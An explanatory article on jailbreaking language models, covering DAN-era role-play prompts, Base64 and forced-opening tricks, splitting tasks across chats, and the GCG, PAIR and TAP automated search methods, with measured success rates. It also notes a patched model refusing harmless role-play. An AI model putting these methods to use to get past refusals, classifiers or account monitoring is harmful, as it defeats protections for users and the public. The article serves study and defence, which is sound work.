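# Manual and automated jailbreak attacks, and how multi-step attacks adapt to a target's defences

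## What a jailbreak is, and what manual, automated and multi-step mean

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, with which a user gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Examples include giving instructions for a weapon, writing malicious software, and revealing a password the model was told to keep secret. Jailbreaks have circulated since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, and developers have responded with better training and, later, with further protections around the model. Some people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, some to commit crimes, and some because their job is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Much of the published evidence comes from red-teaming.

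### Models, agents and refusals

Jailbreaks usually target a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a language model set up to answer messages, and one message and its reply make a turn. An agent is the same kind of model with the means to act, so a jailbroken agent can send a fraudulent email as well as write one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a core language model, a planning component, tools and a memory.

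A raw language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate well more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a bomb recipe, the model becomes more likely to give refusals of that sort. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that no separate part of the program enforces, and the model generally keeps the harmful knowledge. The tendency is also uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, as one would expect if refusal depends on resemblance to past examples.

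People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a related attack, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining about it. In a jailbreak, the user tries to override the developer's wishes, whereas in a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, which is why David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

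Older papers define prompt injection differently. In the survey *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), Deng, Guo and colleagues include cases where a user types an order to ignore earlier instructions, and they reserve "indirect prompt injection" for text planted in outside material. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

### The usual taxonomy, and three questions it runs together

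The same survey supplies a common way of sorting jailbreaks. Deng and colleagues split them into manual and automated, and then split the manual ones again. A manual one-step jailbreak changes the prompt itself, typically by asking the model to play a character whom the rules do not bind. A manual multi-step jailbreak builds up a scenario over several rounds of conversation. An automated jailbreak comes from a program that generates the prompts. Their examples include PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another. (The survey expands the name wrongly. It stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement.)

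The scheme is handy, but it has a hole in it. Manual attacks come in one-step and multi-step kinds, while automated attacks come in one kind only, as though a program could not hold a conversation. The trouble is that the labels answer three separate questions:

- Who writes the next attempt, a person or a program?
- How many turns does the finished attack take?
- How many queries, meaning attempts sent to the target, did it cost to find?

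The number of queries used to find an attack can exceed the number of messages in the finished attack by several orders of magnitude. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a forbidden request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The result is a suffix of about twenty tokens that fits in a single message. PAIR also produces a single-message attack, often in fewer than twenty queries. A role-play prompt copied from a forum is one message too, and nobody may know how many failed attempts its inventor made. Calling all three attacks "one-step" is accurate but gives a defender very little information about any of them.

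Writers use "multi-step" in at least three senses. The most common is an attack spread over many turns of one conversation, which Mao and colleagues call a "jailbreak chain". The attacker opens with a harmless question and moves in small steps towards the forbidden one, so that each message looks only slightly different from the one before.

"Multi-step" can also mean that the attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and gives them to the model in separate conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about starting a car without its key, split between two chats. Neither chat contains the whole request, so a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to flag.

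"Multi-step" can also mean that one part of an attack targets the model's refusals and another targets a filter that checks the model's output, even if both parts fit in one message. The distinction between senses matters because a defence that reads whole conversations may catch a gradual escalation but miss a task split into parts.

Other surveys sort attacks by what the attacker can see or change. Mao and colleagues sort them by the attacker's permissions and by whether the attack acts during training or use. These distinctions are also sensible, but they do not replace the other three questions.

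### One loop for people and programs

Nasr and colleagues describe manual and automated attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising candidates, and updates the method for producing the next batch.

Attacks differ in who or what carries out each step. In a gradient-based attack such as GCG, the program uses the model's internals to calculate which token changes look most likely to help, and keeps those that do. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the candidates, and training updates its weights so that it produces high-scoring attempts more often. A search-based attack leaves the attacking model unchanged and gives it the best earlier attempts to vary. A human red-teamer reads the reply and decides what to type next.

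To illustrate the loop, suppose a small theatre runs a chatbot that answers questions about its programme. The bot also holds the backstage password, "marigold", and has instructions not to tell anyone.

A bored visitor first tries by hand. The visitor asks outright for the password, then claims to be the stage manager, and the bot politely refuses both times. Then the visitor asks what sort of word the password is, and the bot replies that it is a flower. By the visitor's rough scoring, this is the first useful reply. So the visitor drops the impersonation, asks only questions about the password, and learns that it has eight letters and starts with an m. After eleven queries the visitor guesses the password, and the bot confirms it. Rereading the conversation, the visitor finds that four of the questions would have been enough, so the finished attack takes four turns.

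Now a program does this, without a person reading any of the refusals. An attacking model writes twenty different opening messages, and the program sends each in a fresh conversation. A second model scores every reply from 0 to 10 for how much it gives away. The program returns the best three messages to the attacking model, with their replies and scores, and asks for twenty new versions. In the eighth round, one message asks for a short poem about the theatre, and the reply contains the password in its second line. The search took 160 queries, but the finished attack is a single message.

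Deng and colleagues would classify the visitor's attack as manual multi-step and the program's as automated. The program's attack took fewer turns but about fifteen times as many queries. Both attacks are adaptive, because later prompts depended on the bot's replies. If the program had worked through a fixed list of old prompts regardless of the replies, its attack would have been static. A theatre that tested its bot only against such a list would have learned only how the bot handles those prompts.

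### The layers of a target, and what each gives away

The target of an attack is the whole system, which may have several layers. Multi-step attacks use feedback from the target to adapt, so a defence should block attempts and give the attacker as little information as possible.

Refusal training reveals the most to an attacker because the model refuses in sentences. Its reply may identify the part of the request that triggered the refusal, offer a milder version, or answer half the question, as the theatre's bot did. Each of these gives the attacker a hint about what to try next.

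Adversarial training, or training against known attacks, adds jailbreaks to the training examples so that the model learns to refuse those too. The attacker still gets replies in words, but familiar prompts stop working, which is mildly informative because it suggests which prompts the developer has already seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the method effective but imperfect and the result a game of cat and mouse. Developers need specific examples of failure to train on, and attackers keep producing new ones; one initiative gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed collection of attacks protects poorly against an attacker who adapts.

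Classifiers are separate models that label inputs, outputs or internal activity as allowed or forbidden. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model answers, and an output classifier can withhold the answer or cut it off. If the user sees only a stock message, the attacker learns only that something blocked the attempt. If an answer breaks off halfway, the attacker also learns that the model had complied and that only the classifier still blocks the attack. A classifier that reveals its confidence score is much easier to get past, because the attacker can see failed attempts getting closer to passing. Classifiers also need extra computing power, and they block some harmless requests, which limits how strict a developer can reasonably make them.

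Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse across conversations, so it is the layer best placed to notice a task split between them. The attacker gets little or no feedback from it until the developer closes the account. The attacker learns something from the ban but loses the account. The search for a working attack can also be evidence of misuse. David C argues that a prompt injection attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal it early. Anyone who read the logs would notice the 160 queries to the theatre's bot. But some forms of misuse are hard to detect, and bans can affect legitimate safety researchers, whose work looks much like misuse from outside.

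Restricted access means only approved people or organisations can use a model or its riskier abilities. An outsider gets no replies, so the loop cannot start. Someone who gains access, including by stealing an approved account, faces only the other layers of defence.

Engineers call combining several layers of defence "defence-in-depth". A target's security level depends on how many independent layers it has and how little they reveal. Independence is especially important because two filters that learned from similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not by itself solve the problem.

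### What the attacker can see, and what it is worth

Feedback also depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker sees everything inside the model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), its internal states, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has white-box access to it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees. With grey-box access, the attacker also has some inside information, such as a description of the defences or the model's logits, which are the scores it assigns to every possible next token.

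Papers disagree on whether access to logits counts as black-box or white-box. Nasr and colleagues class it as black-box, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, list attacks that use logits as white-box. Transfer attacks also blur the boundary, because the attacker develops a prompt with full access to an open model and then tries it on a closed one.

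Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a price on each kind of feedback. They measure how much a single reply reveals about the thing the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds, as the mutual information *I*, in bits. The number of queries *N* that an attacker needs in order to fail with a probability of at most ε then grows as

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

For a failure rate of one in a hundred, log₂(100) is about 6.6. If each reply leaks a tenth of a bit, the attacker needs around 66 queries, and if it leaks a hundredth of a bit, around 660. The formula is not quite the strict minimum that the paper presents it as, because a reply that settled a yes-or-no question outright would carry one bit and end the search after one query, where the formula gives seven. It still predicted well how the number of queries scaled in the paper's experiments. Across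 seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full written reasoning. For adaptive attacks, halving the leak roughly doubled the queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed starting prompt needed far more queries and did not follow the rule, as expected, since they ignore most of the information in the replies. The tests covered models without the outer layers described above, so the ratios are probably a better guide than the absolute numbers.

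### What the attacker wants

How hard it is to jailbreak a model depends on the attacker's objective. An attacker who wants one forbidden answer needs only a narrow jailbreak, which works for a single request or a small group of them. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It is much more useful to someone who needs help with a long project, and correspondingly harder to find. Developers and governments may disagree sharply about how much a narrow jailbreak matters.

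The most demanding objective is a long task for an agent, such as breaking into a computer network, because the jailbreak has to keep working throughout. If each of twenty steps independently had a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, the whole chain would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The true figure may be much higher, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can often retry a failed one. Agents can also be easier targets than chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which the same underlying model was often more likely to comply with harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot.

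### Counting successes

Nearly every paper on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, and the figure means little until one knows what the authors divided by what. Suppose a single try works with probability *p*, and the attacker makes *k* independent tries. All of them fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k

With *p* at 1%, ten tries give a chance of about 10%, a hundred give 63%, and 392 give 98%.

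In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a paper that reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method had sampled 392 responses per request and counted the request as a success if the best one passed, while GCG had only one response per request. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. They sent each request fifty times, with extra randomness in the sampling, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of seventeen published jailbreaks had scored 88% in an earlier study with a slightly different scoring system. Much of the success credited to jailbreak methods in such comparisons may just come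 from repeated sampling.

The formula holds for one request with a fixed *p*, and an average over many requests can't be substituted for that *p*. Suppose a hundred requests have an average success rate of 1% per try. If each has a 1% chance, about 98 of them will succeed within 392 tries apiece. If one request always works and the other ninety-nine never do, the average is the same, but only that one will succeed, however many tries the attacker makes. An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption of a fixed *p*, because later tries benefit from earlier ones. A developer who closes accounts limits *k*.

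The choice of denominator can change the success rate even more. Suppose fifty people send a thousand queries between them, aimed at ten forbidden requests, and ten queries succeed. The success rate per query is 1%. If the ten successes fall on ten different requests, the rate per request is 100%. If one person sent all ten successful queries, the rate per attacker is 2%. All three figures can be correct for the same set of queries. A company that wants to know how often its safeguards let something through might reasonably use the rate per query, but if the safeguards protect a secret that does its damage once it is out, it matters more whether anyone succeeds even once.

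Every success rate also depends on a judge, human or machine, who decides what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests about politics from one test set and found that only one clearly broke the policy it supposedly violated. They also show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, both systems give way to exactly half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to be too lenient with one system and too severe with the other. Similarly, if the theatre's bot had invented a plausible password, a scoring program that did not know the real one might well have counted the attack as a complete success.

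## Prompts written by hand against early ChatGPT, 2022–2023

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a 22-year-old student identified only as Walker posted a prompt on Reddit for making ChatGPT pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that had escaped its rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how ChatGPT, in character, would answer that the CIA killed President Kennedy and predict the exact minute when AI would become too smart for humans to control. Other users copied the prompt and then began to rewrite it.

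Recent models from the leading companies refuse the original DAN prompts almost without exception. But the craze for writing such prompts is unusually well documented, because researchers interviewed jailbreakers and collected their prompts while it was going on. Their findings show how effective a single hand-written message could be against a model with little protection beyond refusal training.

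### From DAN to DAN 6.0

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They changed the wording until it worked again, and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. By 7 February, according to the news site Vice, Reddit users had both DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called "Simple DAN".

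Walker told The Washington Post that by then it was no longer enough to ask ChatGPT to "pretend". DAN 5.0 therefore added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost some whenever it dropped the character, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. The threat worked even though users could not carry it out. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that the model only predicts likely text, and that a likely response to a death threat is to act frightened and comply.

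Reddit users assumed that OpenAI was patching each version. The company declined to comment, but the assumption is reasonable because its chief technology officer had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Users' reports are still weak evidence about any particular patch, because a chatbot's replies vary from one try to the next. A prompt that works half the time will look broken to about half the people who try it once.

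### Trial and error

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports on 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with people who were attacking language models by hand. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about where the technology was going and wanted its weaknesses known, and some hoped for an audience or a job. None said they wanted to do harm, but the researchers had approached people who posted their jailbreaks openly and then asked them for further names, a method unlikely to reach fraudsters.

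Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, with little planning. One compared the process to hacking at something with a machete, and described losing an hour or two in a trance of trial and error.

Attackers had almost nothing to go on but the model's replies. One interviewee looked for problems in each output, then worked out what wording might fix them. Another asked the model what they should have asked for instead. After a refusal, an attacker might try the same subject as a poem, a forum post or a piece of fiction. One got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them in verse. Some regenerated an answer until they liked the result, or started a new conversation when the old one had gone off track. A few escalated over several turns, which later became a separate attack method.

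Some people wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves and then tried to make it reveal them. Unlike someone attacking the theatre's bot, they could tell a real leak from an invented one because they already knew what the instructions said.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed borrowed freely from each other. One thought the scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who passed ideas around group chats like improvising actors. The interviewees also expected their prompts to stop working. The researchers sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and note that specific techniques tend to go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. By the time the study appeared, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models.

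In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study cited by Inie and colleagues, 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. People without computing training succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

### What people shared, and how well it worked

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from labels that users had given them. The jailbreaks came from 803 known accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active revised and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

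The paper also identifies 131 clusters of similar prompts, which it calls "jailbreak communities". The researchers measured how much editing it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were sufficiently alike, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. Only eleven clusters contained nine or more prompts, and the earliest of these held the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Prompts in another cluster claimed to switch on a "developer mode", and those in another told the model to answer twice, once normally and once as a character who always took the opposite view.

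For the tests, the researchers picked five prompts from each of the eleven large clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The researchers tried every prompt with every question five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts, and counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question.

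On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, the prompts succeeded in 69% of attempts on average, compared with 41% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The improvement looks modest because the question set included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which the model mostly answered anyway. For questions about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. For political lobbying, jailbreaks lowered the rate from 97% to 90%. In one role-play, the model declined to write campaign emails because the task fell outside its character's purpose.

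The prompts also worked on other companies' models, though most were written for ChatGPT. Five had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. People kept sharing that prompt throughout this period, but Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions of the models, so they could not show that it had worked on the public chatbot the whole time. Their collection also missed the first DAN prompts, since its earliest dates from 8 January 2023, some weeks after Walker's post.

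### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts work. One, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third.

Suppose a visitor asks the theatre's bot to play a doorman who loves being asked things and opens every reply with "With pleasure!" The bot has been trained to follow harmless instructions, so it starts that way. Very little of the text the model learned from follows "With pleasure!" with a refusal, so the bot becomes more likely to give the password. DAN prompts work similarly, combining dense instructions for playing the part with a fixed label at the start of each answer.

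Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Suppose the visitor sends the same question in Morse code. The bot can read Morse because its original training included plenty of it, but the developer's examples of questions to refuse were all in ordinary language. So the bot understands the question but doesn't treat it as one to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Asking GPT-4 to begin with a compliant opening worked on seven requests, while asking it to begin with "Hello!" worked on two. Telling it not to use the usual refusal phrases worked on eight, and reversing those rules worked on none. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea of competing objectives, since the changes kept the prompt's form and removed only the pressure to comply.

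For mismatched generalisation, they encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. This worked on 11 of the 32 with GPT-4 but only one with the weaker GPT-3.5, mostly because GPT-3.5 couldn't make sense of the encoded text, so the more capable model was easier to jailbreak this way. Combining several techniques worked on 30 of the 32 with GPT-4.

For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The paper calls this an adaptive attack, although it did not adjust to the model's replies. It used a fixed list of attacks and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, which raises the success rate in much the same way as repeated tries.

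The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so they confirmed their explanation only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both of its ideas, and tests the second by combining techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

### Copying, patching and rewriting

A DAN prompt was a single message that came close to a universal jailbreak, because the user could paste it in and add almost any question. Most users had done none of the trial and error that produced it. If an author makes a hundred failed queries while developing a prompt and a thousand people copy it, the search averages a tenth of a query per person.

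Attackers also didn't need a separate attack to get past content filters. Shen and colleagues tried adding three filters available at the time. OpenAI's lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3 and 2. OpenAI's filter cut the success rate of the single most effective prompt by 43 points, but an attacker could simply paste a different one. A longer attack would have taken more work for very little gain.

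Patches were the main reason a prompt stopped working, and prompt writers responded by revising it. Together they followed the same loop as an automated attack, but more slowly. People proposed prompts and argued in the comments about whether they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users voted prompts up or down and the page listed them by net votes. People then used the top-ranked prompts as material for the next round. The series from DAN to DAN 6.0 was an adaptive attack, although anyone who pasted in DAN 5.0 unchanged was making a static one.

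Shen and colleagues found signs of this in the length of the prompts, which peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. Yet longer prompts did not clearly work better. The correlation between length and success was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few prompts, so some of the additions may not have helped. Other prompt writers relied on secrecy. Members of some Discord groups asked each other not to post prompts in public, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord.

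For much of 2023, jailbreak writers stayed ahead of OpenAI's defences. The tested prompts had an average success rate of 69% on the March version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version. On the version of 6 November the average fell to 10%, and 39 of the 55 prompts scored below 10%. Shen and colleagues then attached some of the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, and the model still refused. It had apparently learned to recognise the prompts themselves, though the researchers could only infer this because OpenAI had announced no such safeguard.

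Claude v1.3 had behaved the same way some months earlier. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it refused every harmful request that came with a role-play prompt, but it also refused a harmless one, and other kinds of attack still worked. Training a model to refuse familiar role-play prompts blocks some legitimate role-play and leaves attackers free to use other methods.

Small changes to a jailbreak prompt could make it more effective. Random typing errors in 5% of a prompt's words raised the success rate of the best prompt on the November model from 48% to 78%. On average, a prompt needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat its earlier score.

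### The same prompts on newer models

The most direct test of old prompts on newer models is a small pilot, Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt*. Its 64 test cases included 17 from the DAN era. According to an automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex complied with none of the 64 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with almost none. A very small version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with three of the five DAN prompts it received, so the original wording can still work on some models.

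Wei and colleagues had suggested that a future GPT-5 might learn to read ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 handled badly, and that such new abilities would give attackers more options. In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Codex decoded a ROT13 request, restated it and refused, so for that cipher, at least, safety training had kept pace with the model's abilities.

People still write jailbreaks by hand, including the pseudonymous Pliny, and role-play has remained useful for longer than the prompts that made it famous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that single-message jailbreaks of all kinds raised the share of unsafe replies from 11% to 19%, with role-play and template prompts among the most effective. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect exact copies of public prompts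 to do poorly because companies patch them, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording. In July 2026, combinations of these techniques produced universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

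## Automated search for a single prompt: GCG, PAIR and TAP

In the second half of 2023, researchers published three programs that search for jailbreaks without a person writing each attempt: GCG in July, PAIR in October and TAP in December. Each finds attacks that fit in a single message, as a DAN prompt does. GCG changes a string of tokens piece by piece and needs access to a model's internals. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write attempts in ordinary English, and they need only the target's replies. Later programs search for whole strategies, and in the most recent work AI agents rewrite the attack program.

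### GCG: swapping one token at a time

GCG, introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that it can alter. It scores each version of the suffix by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. Scoring by how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer would require the attacker to write that answer first, and most requests have many possible answers.

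For the theatre's bot, that opening might be "Sure, here is the backstage password". After starting this way, the bot is unlikely to refuse, as with the doorman's "With pleasure!" The opening also needs to restate the request, because a program that aimed only for "Sure" could settle on a suffix that made the bot agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

The score is a loss, which the program tries to make as small as possible:

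loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The loss is about 6.9 if the model has a one in a thousand chance of starting with the chosen opening, and about 0.7 if the chance is one in two.

Finding a better suffix is hard because text is made of discrete tokens. A program attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but one searching for a suffix has to replace whole tokens. A suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of around 32,000 give 640,000 possible single-token changes, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long.

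GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix, and it shortlists those tokens. The estimate is rough because gradients describe tiny changes, and swapping a token is a big one. GCG therefore picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best and starts again.

AutoPrompt, an earlier program, worked almost the same way, but it chose one position first and considered replacements only there, whereas GCG considers every position at once. This small change made a large difference. When Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that would make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 sentences and AutoPrompt for 25. On Llama-2, which had more safety training, GCG succeeded for 57 and AutoPrompt for 3.

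To get a universal jailbreak, the program adds up the losses for several requests and searches for one suffix that lowers the total. It starts with a single request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. After a search over 25 requests, one suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, and another on 84% of the same requests to Llama-2.

### Transfer to closed models

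GCG needs white-box access, so it cannot run directly on a closed model like GPT-4. Zou and colleagues instead searched for suffixes on open models and sent the finished ones to closed models, relying on the attack to transfer.

Zou and colleagues tested 388 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the requests succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4. With the best single suffix for each model, the rates rose to 47% and 35%. They also tried several suffixes in turn and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate to 87% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, and gave 66% on Google's PaLM-2, 48% on the first Claude and 2% on Claude 2. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, so second-hand accounts often disagree.

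It is not obvious why a meaningless string found on one model should work on another, especially one that tokenizes text differently. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna may share weaknesses with the GPT models because it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This would explain the much lower success rate on Claude 2, but so would better safety training. They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse. The loss on the open models kept falling, but success on the closed models began to drop about halfway through the search, presumably because the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

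GCG suffixes transferred less well in later tests. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), who introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, found that suffixes from Vicuna worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 4% to a newer GPT-4. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), who introduced TAP in *Tree of Attacks*, got none of 50 to work on GPT-4. These tests differed from the original in using suffixes from a single open model, but Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that companies had also updated their models to resist GCG.

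The original study also includes a small experiment that combined GCG with manual editing. For the requests where the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to thirty seconds each rewording the readable part of the prompt, which GCG never changes. Nearly all of these requests then worked.

### PAIR: one language model attacks another

PAIR's automated method is closer to what the DAN writers did. It borrows from social engineering, which means talking people into things they should not do. It uses three language models as attacker, target and judge.

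The attacker's instructions describe the forbidden goal and suggest an approach, such as role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, and the program sends it to the target. The judge checks the prompt and the reply to determine whether the jailbreak worked. If not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes what to improve, then a new prompt. The target receives only the latest prompt.

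Anyone with ordinary access to a chatbot can run this loop, because it needs only the target's answers. It also needs an attacker model that won't refuse to write jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, an open-weight model with little safety training, which found jailbreaks for 88 of 100 requests to Vicuna. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the number fell to 69. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its own safety training and because it was less able to follow the required format.

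Against other targets, PAIR succeeded on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4, but on only 4% to Llama-2, 3% to an early Claude and none to Claude 2. Role-play, much the same technique that people on Reddit had used, accounted for 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna.

Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a run. Chao and colleagues got the best results from many short runs, with at most three attempts in each and ninety across all runs. When a run went past fifty attempts, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength therefore seems to come from starting afresh many times, which is closer to repeated sampling than to learning from a refusal.

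The choice of judge also affects the results. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with human annotators on a hundred replies. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, partly because it mistook only 7% of harmless replies for jailbreaks. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's success rates may be too low. But the search tries up to ninety prompts per request and stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so false positives could also push the rates up.

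### TAP: branching and pruning

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) keeps PAIR's three roles but adds branching and pruning to the search. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards any that no longer make the forbidden request, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies, and if none is a full success, the program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. With one variation per prompt and no pruning, TAP would be the same as PAIR.

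Suppose the attacker writes four messages to the theatre's bot, and one asks which flowers would look good on stage. The bot would answer, but the answer wouldn't help the attacker get the password. TAP discards that message before it reaches the bot, which saves a query.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries per request | PAIR success | PAIR queries per request |
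|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

The TAP paper then tested the attack without each new feature in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though this version was run forty times per request and one success was enough. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. TAP keeps a limited number of prompts after each round, and without the check, off-topic ones could take all the places.

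These rates describe models that are now old, and they were never very comparable between papers. For GCG on Llama-2, Zou and colleagues reported success on 56% of individual requests. Mehrotra and colleagues give 54%, citing Chao and colleagues, whose revised paper gives 2%. The tests used different requests and judges, and a difference that large has little to do with the attack.

### What a search costs

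With 256,000 evaluations for a full GCG search against about twenty queries for PAIR, GCG costs 12,800 times as much.

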